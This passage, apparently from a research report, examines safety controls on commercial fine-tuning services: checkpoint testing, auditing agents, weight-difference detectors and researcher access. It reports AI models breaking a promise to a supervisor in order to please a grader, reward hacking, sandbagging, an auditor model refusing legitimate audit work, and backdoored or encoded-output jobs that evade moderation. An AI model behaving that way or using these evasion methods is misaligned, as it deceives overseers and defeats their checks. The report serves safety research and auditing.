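OpenAI and Microsoft already test the checkpoint from a paused job, but it is less clear how often a provider should test. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 lost most of its refusals within six updates, so a test every 50 updates would have shown only the final state.

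Studies also disagree about which checkpoints are riskiest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models. The models usually learned the customer's task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmful answers often became more common early in training and then declined. The two studies measured different things, and a model can refuse dangerous requests but still behave badly in other ways. A provider therefore can't assume that either early or late checkpoints are safe and should test each one it makes available.

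*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also tested smaller training steps as an option for services that don't give customers checkpoints. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance. A provider could get some of this benefit by capping the step size customers can choose, which would be much simpler than changing the loss.

### Why reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to inspect

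A reinforcement file contains no target answers for the provider to screen, because the model writes its own. In a common form of the method, the weights change in proportion to

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R}) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer the model wrote to prompt $x$, $R_i$ is the grader's score for it, and $\bar{R}$ is the average score for that prompt. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction of change in the weights that makes the answer more likely. Answers that score above average therefore become more common, and the rest become rarer.

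Suppose two customers submit the same file of questions about medicines. One customer's grader gives a point to answers that warn about overdoses, and the other's gives a point to answers that leave the warning out. Screening the file could not distinguish the two jobs, even though the second would train a dangerous model.

A provider can read the reference answer used by an exact-match grader, the code of a grading program, and the instructions given to a grading model. A customer's own grading program on Cloud Run is harder to examine. The provider could still send any grader pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, and see which scores higher. That would reveal a grader that openly rewards harmful answers, but not one that scores test answers differently from those it receives in training.

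Even a grader written in good faith can reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI warns customers about reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving correct answers. For instance, if a bank's grader rewards customer satisfaction, the model might learn to promise refunds that the bank doesn't offer. The provider therefore has to check the sampled answers as well as the grader.

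A training run can produce a lot of answers. A sample log in OpenAI's guide covers one training step that produced about 500 answers and 1.7 million tokens of reasoning. If the job's other 19 steps were similar, the whole job would produce about 10,000 answers and 33 million tokens. Reading a random sample is much less work. If 1% of the answers are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 500 has a 99% chance. It makes sense to read more from the later steps, because an answer that the grader rewards should become more common as training goes on.

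Microsoft already collects the prompts, answers and grades from each checkpoint of a reinforcement fine-tuning job. *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025) announced a feature that shows them to customers, so they can notice a bad grader or reward hacking before they waste money. The announcement doesn't mention Microsoft checking the same answers for safety, although adding such a check looks fairly easy.

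Not all defences for supervised training work in reinforcement learning either. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested preventive steering, which adds a direction associated with malice to the model's internal activity during training so that training doesn't have to shift the weights that way. It worked well in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning it stopped the model from learning the task.

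### When protection changes the experiment

The researcher with the model organism wants to know what a particular set of data does to a model. If the provider secretly adds safety examples or reduces the weight of harmful ones, the researcher is studying a different training process without knowing it.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how an undisclosed defence could mislead researchers. As the share of harmful training examples rose from 5% to 25%, Llama-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 10.7% to 27.9% with ordinary training, but stayed between 0.9% and 1.3% with Antibody. The defence worked as intended, but a researcher who didn't know about it would conclude that the amount of harmful data hardly matters. Secretly mixing harmless conversations into the training data could also lead a researcher to credit an unrelated technique for a model's safety, since Dubiński and colleagues'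 models looked safe on standard questions after such mixing.

Kaczér and colleagues made part of this conflict measurable. They wanted defences that prevent emergent misalignment but still let a model learn the narrow bad behaviour in the file, such as writing insecure code. One method they tried penalises any departure from the original model:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

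$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the tuned model's predictions differ from those of the original model $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but it also blocked the narrow behaviour and made the model worse at learning an artificial arithmetic task that conflicted with what it already knew. It would hinder an honest customer with an unusual task as well as the researcher.

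Inoculation prompting was less restrictive. During training, it adds an instruction to misbehave, so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction, and then removes the instruction afterwards. It still reduced the narrow bad behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions could bring the misalignment back. The best overall method added ordinary examples to the training data, using ones that misaligned models predict much less well than the original model does. It let models learn both the harmless tasks and the narrow bad behaviour, though the experiments used small open-weight models.

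A provider could avoid misleading researchers by publishing which method it uses, and how strongly, even if it keeps the exact safety examples private. Researchers could then run the same training on an open-weight model with and without that method to estimate its effect. OpenAI didn't disclose its training process for GPT-3.5, and Eiras and colleagues warn that later studies of the same model could therefore get different results. Monitoring is easier to combine with research, because reading a model's activity or testing its checkpoints doesn't change what it learns.

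## Can an audit of the finished model decide its release?

Before releasing a tuned model, OpenAI and Microsoft send it harmful requests and measure how often it gives bad answers. That works for a model that misbehaves whenever someone asks, but it can miss one that misbehaves only under a condition known to whoever trained it and not to the tester, such as when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

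Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to build eight harmful models for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Many of these looked fairly safe when tested on a standard list of 330 harmful requests. Their danger became clear only when the researchers adapted the requests to match each model's training data.

Hidden conditions can also arise by accident, as they did in the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixtures with as little as 5% insecure code. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four small models on well-behaved examples from one domain made them behave worse in that domain. After training on good examples about privacy, Llama-3.2-3B's misalignment rate on privacy questions was 31.2%, compared with 13% after training on examples about safety. The damage mostly stayed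 within the domain of the training data, so a general test could easily miss it.

### Would the same model pass twice?

A release test also has to give consistent results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested 150 checkpoints of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained the models on Alpaca, Dolly and variants of both, and repeated each run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices during training. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four epochs of training on Dolly, Llama complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

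Scores also changed when the researchers repeated the test on the same model, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. They generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging a model by one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends using at least three answers per prompt.

This matters most for models near the pass mark. Suppose a category has 100 test questions and a model passes with up to five harmful answers. If the model gives a harmful answer to each question with probability $p$, independently, it passes with probability

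$$\sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{100}{k} p^k (1-p)^{100-k}$$

Suppose an audit tests a model on 100 randomly chosen prompts and passes it if no more than 5 answers are harmful. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 3% has a 92% chance of passing, compared with 62% at a rate of 5% and 18% at 8%. A customer who submitted the 8% model three times, with new prompts each time, would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once. If the provider linked the three submissions and allowed 15 harmful answers across all 300 prompts, the chance would fall to about 3%.

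In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model had failed the release test even though an earlier model had passed with the same data, seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, so the cause was probably on OpenAI's side. However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites experiments in which training runs diverged even with every seed fixed, because the computations were not perfectly repeatable.

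Fraser and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. One job trained for 42 minutes and then went through a 13-minute release test, according to its log. On average, the tuned models complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards. A test that only counts refusals would have rated the model tuned on Dolly safer than the original, but that model also wrote a death threat and a sexual insult, and the researchers saw nothing like them from the original.

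### An agent that investigates the job

An auditing agent can read the training file, form a theory about what the model has learned, and test it. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, as their agent and gave it six tools. It could read training examples one at a time, get a summary of the whole file, and send the same prompt to the original and tuned models. It could also run the standard list of 330 harmful requests, run a version of that list adapted to the training data, and write and run Python code. It could use the tools in any order, and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

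The eight harmful jobs included training models to misbehave only after a secret cue, training models to exchange encoded harmful messages, training on a file with 1% harmful examples, and subliminal learning from a misaligned model. OpenAI's public moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the files. In the file with 1% harmful examples, it flagged only harmless examples.

The five harmless jobs used Alpaca, HelpSteer (a collection of rated answers), questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The researchers chose some of these because they were likely to cause false alarms. They audited each of the 13 jobs 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

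| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
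| Data, questions, adapted requests and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless by itself, because the agent needed the training data to work out what to ask. In one audit, the agent read three examples, worked out how the file encoded text, and sent both models a harmful question in the same code. The original model gave a confused reply and the tuned one gave a harmful answer. The summary helped the agent find the 1% of examples that were harmful, which it would probably have missed by reading a few lines. With all its tools, the agent caught every kind of harmful job at least some of the time, though it did worst on subliminal learning.

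More tools didn't always help, and some of the jumps in the table come from the coarse scoring. With all tools, flagging every score of 9 or 10 caught about 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models (56.2%) and wrongly flagged one of the 100 audits of harmless models. Avoiding that one false alarm meant flagging only scores of 10, which caught about 10 of the 160 (6.2%).

Groups of agents gave more stable results than single agents. Ten agents audited a job separately, and then a lead agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents could only read the training data and question both models, the group detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools. A single agent may fixate on a few odd examples, but a lead agent can check whether the others saw the same problem.

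Cost is not a serious obstacle. An audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. At about $1 each, eleven agents would cost about $11, less than a tenth of the price of training. An audit with the full set of tools costs more.

Egler and colleagues say the agent isn't ready for production, because attackers could still often evade it. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also had to choose the auditor model carefully, because Claude Opus 4, a larger model, refused to work with some of the dangerous or encoded material due to its own safeguards. A provider may therefore need an auditor with fewer safeguards than the models it sells.

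### Why most flags would be wrong

If a share $\pi$ of all jobs is harmful, and an audit has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of flagged jobs that really are harmful is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful. With a detection rate $d$ of 56.2% and a false positive rate $f$ of 1%, the audit flags about 6 of the harmful jobs and misses about 4. It also flags about 100 harmless jobs, so only about 5% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056%, or one harmless job in 1,800.

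The 1% false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. It comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, and even if those audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. They weren't independent, because they covered only five jobs. Twenty audits of the Alpaca model are good evidence of how consistently the agent judges Alpaca, but very weak evidence of how it would judge a model fine-tuned on a law firm's contracts. Ordinary customers' jobs might well cause fewer false alarms than these five, but this experiment can't show whether they would.

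Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.056% would require auditing about 5,300 different harmless jobs with no false alarms. Outside researchers would have to pay for the training, about $640,000 at $120 a job. A large provider already has thousands of customers' models and would pay only for the audits, but it would still have to establish that the jobs were harmless.

Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. Earlier experiments found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals, and the teaching examples of insecure code could help someone attack software. These three cases suggest that the agent sometimes found a real weakness in a job that the researchers had labelled harmless. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because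 it thought the data taught false medical information.

A flag therefore justifies holding a model for review, but not rejecting it automatically. Reviewing about 106 of 10,000 jobs is manageable, especially when the agent's report includes the prompts and answers that led to the flag, which a person can check quickly. The report wouldn't show whether a flawed model was a researcher's model organism, so reviewers would have to ask the customer. A low score is much weaker evidence than a flag, because 44% of the audits of harmful jobs gave low scores. Filters on the model's prompts and answers would still be needed for harmful models that passed the audit.

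### Newer auditors and harder targets

Current models are much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, so a new version of the agent would probably detect more. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 13-job test with a 2026 model. A better auditor might also raise more false alarms, because a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers from a harmless model too. Comparing the tuned model's answers with the original's should help avoid these false alarms.

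Two 2026 studies tested auditors on models with hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further to make it less likely to disclose its behaviour. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model without seeing the training data and made up to ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the investigated model to continue.

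Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target model. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Egler and colleagues' 56.2% may therefore depend just as much on which eight harmful jobs they chose.

Useful evidence didn't always lead the agents to a correct answer. One target's hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A tool showed that the target's internal activity involved the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered another tool, the agent never used it.

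Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the tuned model report what it had learned. They trained hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, and then trained a single LoRA add-on that made all of them describe their behaviours. If $\theta_0$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ the change that gave version $i$ its behaviour, and $A$ the add-on, the first stage of training minimises

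$$-\sum_i \log p_{\theta_0 + \Delta_i + A}(y_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question about the model's behaviour and $y_i$ is the correct description. Only $A$ changes. An auditor can then attach $A$ to a new tuned model and ask the same question.

The researchers tested this on nine models that had secretly learned to answer harmful requests in encoded form. A second model condensed the reports into five guesses, and one of these was right in 57.8% of runs. The reports described the loss of refusals but never the encoding. On AuditBench, an agent with the add-on succeeded 59% of the time, about the same as Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool. The add-on requires a lot of preparation for each base model but few resources for each later job, which suits a provider with many customers and few base models.

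Neither result is comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, because every AuditBench model and all nine covertly tuned models had something to find. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their add-on has a high false positive rate and often reports behaviours from its own training that the audited model doesn't have. It mentioned sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) in 33.0% of answers from two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. Its reports can give an investigator useful clues, but they are far too unreliable for a release decision.

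### Comparing the model before and after training

The provider also has the original model, so an audit can look for what changed inside it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in their internal activity:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n) \right)$$

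Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the list of numbers that represents the $j$-th token of text $x_n$ at the middle layer, and $N$ is 10,000. The researchers used the first five tokens of each text. They translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into related words, and also added it to the tuned model's activity to exaggerate what training had changed. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

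A GPT-5 agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. But the traces were strongest when the whole training file covered one subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average scores fell below the level needed to identify even the broad topic. General chat training left little or no trace.

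A simpler comparison copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the two models give to each possible next token $v$ after a text $x$:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{original}}(x)$$

The method lists the tokens whose scores rise most often across ordinary text. It found more relevant words than the method based on internal activity at every mixture the researchers tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data. On models with many implanted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases.

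Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better audit. Sheshadri and colleagues' tools for reading internal activity did worse than their best prompting tools. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) finds the tasks on which the original and tuned models' predictions differ most, then looks for content that recurs only in the tuned model's answers. Choosing the tasks by differences in internal activity instead worked no better.

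A model's internals may be more useful for detecting harm that doesn't yet show in its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal activity down into simpler features, to filter out differences in style, then measured the size of the remaining change on 10 to 30 prompts. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, this perfectly separated clean models from models trained on data with 1% harmful medical advice, while a test based on the models' answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that a "toxic persona" became active inside GPT-4o before its behaviour changed.

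The method's AUROC was lower on another small model, at about 0.82, and on Qwen models tuned with rank-4 LoRA, at between 0.82 and 0.86. The LoRA result matters because Microsoft's service uses LoRA. Parekh tested only models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, so whether the method works on models hundreds of times larger is an open question.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) classifies fine-tuning jobs using only the change in the weights, which it compares with changes from jobs already known to be harmful or harmless. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four tests. In one of them, the harmful and harmless jobs used the same prompts and differed only in whether the answers complied or refused. Using the size of the change alone gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.74, so most of the information seems to be in the direction of the change.

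These scores don't show how many ordinary customers such methods would wrongly flag. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) reports false alarms for one check, which looks for models edited to remove refusals. It wrongly flagged 5 of 37 harmless models that people had modified and published, or 13.5%. These were 3 of 26 ordinary fine-tunes and 2 of 9 merges, which combine the weights of several models. At that rate, the check would stop about 1,350 of 10,000 harmless jobs. The paper's threshold balances false alarms against misses, so a provider could reduce false alarms by accepting more misses.

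Auditing a finished model is difficult partly because every fine-tuning job changes the model. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is a challenge to work out which features of a tuned model come from the fine-tuning itself. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore paired each model that had a hidden behaviour with a harmless counterpart, trained on the same prompts, including the secret cue, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the counterparts, so the methods had found signs of fine-tuning rather than of the hidden behaviour.

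The researchers' best method turned the change in the weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. But the researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to pick it out from the rest. Each method also failed on some models built to evade it, and the researchers don't claim to have a complete detector.

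A provider could use the same kind of control in a real audit. Because it has the customer's file, it could replace the answers in it with the original model's answers, train a second model on the result, and see which changes appear only in the customer's version. Doing this for every job would double the cost of training, but doing it only for the 106 or so flagged jobs in the earlier example, at $120 each, would add about $13,000 to a training bill of $1.2 million.

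## What do researchers need that these services refuse?

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported discovering emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour beyond the task in the training data. They did part of this work as ordinary customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, they trained GPT-4o and an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 examples of code that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. No example included an instruction to express harmful opinions, but GPT-4o afterwards gave troubling answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*.

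*Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper, describes the controls. When the team trained the model on secure code, no misalignment appeared, so practice at coding was not the cause. When they kept the insecure code but had users in the prompts ask for it and give a reason, the misalignment almost disappeared. The harm therefore seems to come more from the deception in the examples than from the flawed code. Each control needed its own training job, so the team could not have reached this conclusion by prompting GPT-4o.

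Other outsiders then used the same service to check the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* trained a dated version of GPT-4o on the insecure code and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. The largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on deception. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, an Alignment Forum post, repeated the training with OpenAI's default settings. It proposed a different explanation, that the training breaks the controls developers add to a model and the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text.

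Researchers could test that explanation by comparing the tuned GPT-4o with its base model, the version that existed before OpenAI taught it to follow instructions and refuse, but OpenAI doesn't offer that version. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports that the effect also appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences. This is some indirect evidence against the explanation, because such models have fewer controls to lose. Wang and colleagues had more options as OpenAI staff. They could read GPT-4o's internal activity, and they also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning.

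### A study that needed a partner inside the company

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader instead of doing what its developers want. The two aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so to tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader.

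They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on either preference, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour. Suppose that a model uses a style in a share $a$ of its answers after reading that the grader wants it and the developer wants the opposite, and in a share $b$ after reading the reverse. The measure is

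$$\log \frac{a}{1-a} - \log \frac{b}{1-b}$$

A positive value means that the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when the model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never, because the plain percentage then has little room to change.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They tuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, for a total of 144. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models tuned from later checkpoints sided with the grader more. For pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and leadership, the preference changed much less over the run.

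They then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logarithmic measure, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers needed many attempts before the documents worked reliably. Still, a developer would want to know that a model's honesty may depend on what it predicts the grader will reward.

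No customer could have run this study, because OpenAI never sold access to the checkpoints or to a version of o3 without safety training. Even in the partnership, an OpenAI employee carried out most of the training. Such deep access appears to be rare. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, its example of deep access at Anthropic was one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Anthropic had recently given employee-level access.

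### What researchers asked for in 2023

Bucknall and Trager studied these needs more systematically. They collected 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023, starting with work from five AI organisations and adding papers that cited it, and recorded what kind of model access each paper used. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied their own company's models. Only one of the 18 academic papers studied a model built by the researchers' own organisation, while ten used open-source models and five used an interface. None of the 19 alignment papers relied on an interface, although almost three quarters involved fine-tuning. These figures probably overstate how much safety research happens inside companies, because the search began with companies' publications. They also leave out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of access.

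The interviews partly fill that gap. Seven of the 12 researchers, all based mainly in academia, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how models respond to fine-tuning and said that without a practical way to do it, "I basically won't be able to do the project". At the time, that researcher found the largest open-source models too expensive and complicated to train. Seven interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders could use only through interfaces.

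Eight researchers complained that they knew too little about the models they were studying. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who explained a model's odd behaviour by its training on human feedback, then learned that the company hadn't trained that model on human feedback. When someone fine-tunes a closed model, both the original training and the provider's fine-tuning method may be secret.

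Needs also varied by field. People who test what models can do were fairly content with prompting. Those who study how models work internally wanted almost every kind of access, although most were still working on very small models. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies offer researchers at least supervised fine-tuning with a published method, the probabilities behind each answer, stable model versions, information about training, and families of related models. They did not include access to internal activity because it was sensitive and the methods for using it were immature.

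### What evaluators need to find the worst case

Charnock and colleagues consider a narrower group, the outside evaluators who test new models for dangerous capabilities. Their lowest level of access includes a helpful-only model, because a refusal can hide what a model is able to do. It also includes earlier checkpoints, the model's written reasoning and the option to turn off filters. Their middle level adds "unfiltered fine-tuning" on the evaluator's own data, and their highest adds custom loss functions, gradients and full access to internal activity.

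The researchers link these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They think companies could provide the middle level now, and note that outside evaluators had not yet tried the highest level on a closed model. Outside evaluators also had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. It would be difficult to design, run and repeat a set of fine-tuning experiments in a week. The levels are the researchers' own interpretation of the code and are based on public information, so private arrangements may be more generous.

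The case for going beyond prompting comes largely from Casper and colleagues. An auditor can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so is likely to miss a failure with a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million sets off the bad behaviour, an auditor who sends 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With black-box access, an auditor also can't tell from a refusal whether the model or its filters produced it. Fine-tuning lets auditors test for harmful abilities that safety training has only hidden, because it can bring them back.

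Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If it doesn't, prompting can only produce more examples of untailored answers. But if no classifier can predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the auditor has better evidence that the model isn't using that information.

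*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum that every audit needs, because they show how a system behaves and work regardless of what is inside it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, the best prompting tools beat tools that examine a model's internals, which suggests that such tools are currently less useful than Casper and colleagues hoped. Helpful-only models and fine-tuning therefore look more useful at present for judging whether a model is dangerous than access to its internals.

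Internal access matters more for explaining why training goes wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded internal activity while the models read test questions, before any harmful fine-tuning. That activity helped predict how misaligned the models' answers would be after the fine-tuning. A provider could use a reliable version of this method to choose which questions to ask a fine-tuned model, but outside researchers can't develop it on a closed model.

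### What public services provide

The table compares these needs with what the public documentation of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon describes, as of early December 2026.

| What researchers need | What it is for | Public services for closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful data | Building model organisms | Refused when the checks work | Possible |
| Base model | Separating the effects of early and later training | Not offered | Often published |
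| Helpful-only model | Measuring ability without refusals | Not offered to the public | Researchers can make one |
| Reinforcement learning with their own grader | Studying reward hacking | Google; Amazon for one Nova model; Microsoft for existing or approved customers | Possible |
| Custom loss function | Testing defences that change the training | Not offered | Possible |
| Checkpoints from their own job | Seeing when a behaviour appears | A few | As many as they can store |
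| Checkpoints from the developer's training | Seeing how the original model got its behaviour | Not offered | Sometimes published |
| Internal activity and gradients | Explaining a behaviour | Not offered | Possible |
| A stable version | Repeating an experiment | Until the developer retires it | Permanent |

Access has worsened in at least one respect. The Future of Life Institute's example of deep access at OpenAI in 2025 was the company's public reinforcement fine-tuning service, which OpenAI has since closed.

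The services don't offer most of these items to anyone, whatever data they submit. A provider could offer some of them without much new risk. For instance, Bucknall and Trager point out that publishing the fine-tuning method would reveal little about the original model. Offering a helpful-only model would be riskier, because anyone who can query it already has what the abuser in the opening example was trying to make.

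### Why a working screen rejects the research

Building a model organism of harmful behaviour usually requires training data that teaches the behaviour. A screen that catches 90% of files pairing dangerous questions with compliant answers will stop about nine in ten researchers who submit such files, and raising the detection rate to 99% would stop nearly all of them.

More careful inspection doesn't solve this. By Bayes' rule, a provider that has examined a job should believe

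$$\frac{\Pr(\text{research} \mid \text{job})}{\Pr(\text{abuse} \mid \text{job})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{job} \mid \text{research})}{\Pr(\text{job} \mid \text{abuse})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{research})}{\Pr(\text{abuse})}$$

where "job" covers the data, the training run and the finished model. If researchers and abusers submit the same kinds of jobs equally often, the middle fraction is 1, and the provider knows no more about the customer's purpose than it did before looking. Real jobs may differ a little. A provider might recognise a published research dataset or notice that the customer has also submitted a matching control. But an abuser can download the same dataset and pay for the same control. To tell the two apart reliably, the provider needs information about the customer.

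Researchers can still train some model organisms through these services. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the insecure code through OpenAI's service, more than a year after the original paper. Insecure code doesn't fit neatly into OpenAI's published categories, which may be why the jobs succeeded. OpenAI could start refusing such jobs if it adopted a screen like Chen and colleagues' forecasting system, which would probably flag this file.

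Partial rejection can also spoil an experiment. If a screen accepted secure code and rejected insecure code, researchers could train the control model but not the model they wanted to compare it with. A researcher who deletes flagged examples until the file passes ends up studying a weaker dataset than planned, filtered by a classifier whose rules are secret. Over time, outside researchers would build only the model organisms that providers allow, and audits would be tested mainly against those.

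Research on the services themselves can depend on their checks failing. The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the eight harmful models that Egler and colleagues built for their auditing agent were possible only because OpenAI's checks let them through. If the checks had worked perfectly, outsiders would have seen only rejected files, and couldn't have learned from those whether a cleverer attempt would succeed.

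### Repeating an experiment after the model has gone

Emergent misalignment was surprising enough that other people wanted to check it, and they could because OpenAI still sold fine-tuning of the same model. OpenAI is due to switch off GPT-4o in January 2027, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o half of the experiment on its service. The public can't repeat the o3 study because it never had the checkpoints.

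A replication needs more than a fixed version of the model. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) points out that a deployed system may have many filters around the model, which developers can change quickly. For example, image generators from OpenAI and Google added words to users' prompts to make the people pictured more diverse. If a provider tightens its output filter between two studies, the second team may find fewer harmful answers from an identical tuned model and wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

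Harrington and Vermeulen credit Google with publishing stable versions of Gemini and announcing when it will withdraw them. This lets researchers finish a set of related experiments before the model is withdrawn, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check the results two years later.

### Suspended accounts and legal risk

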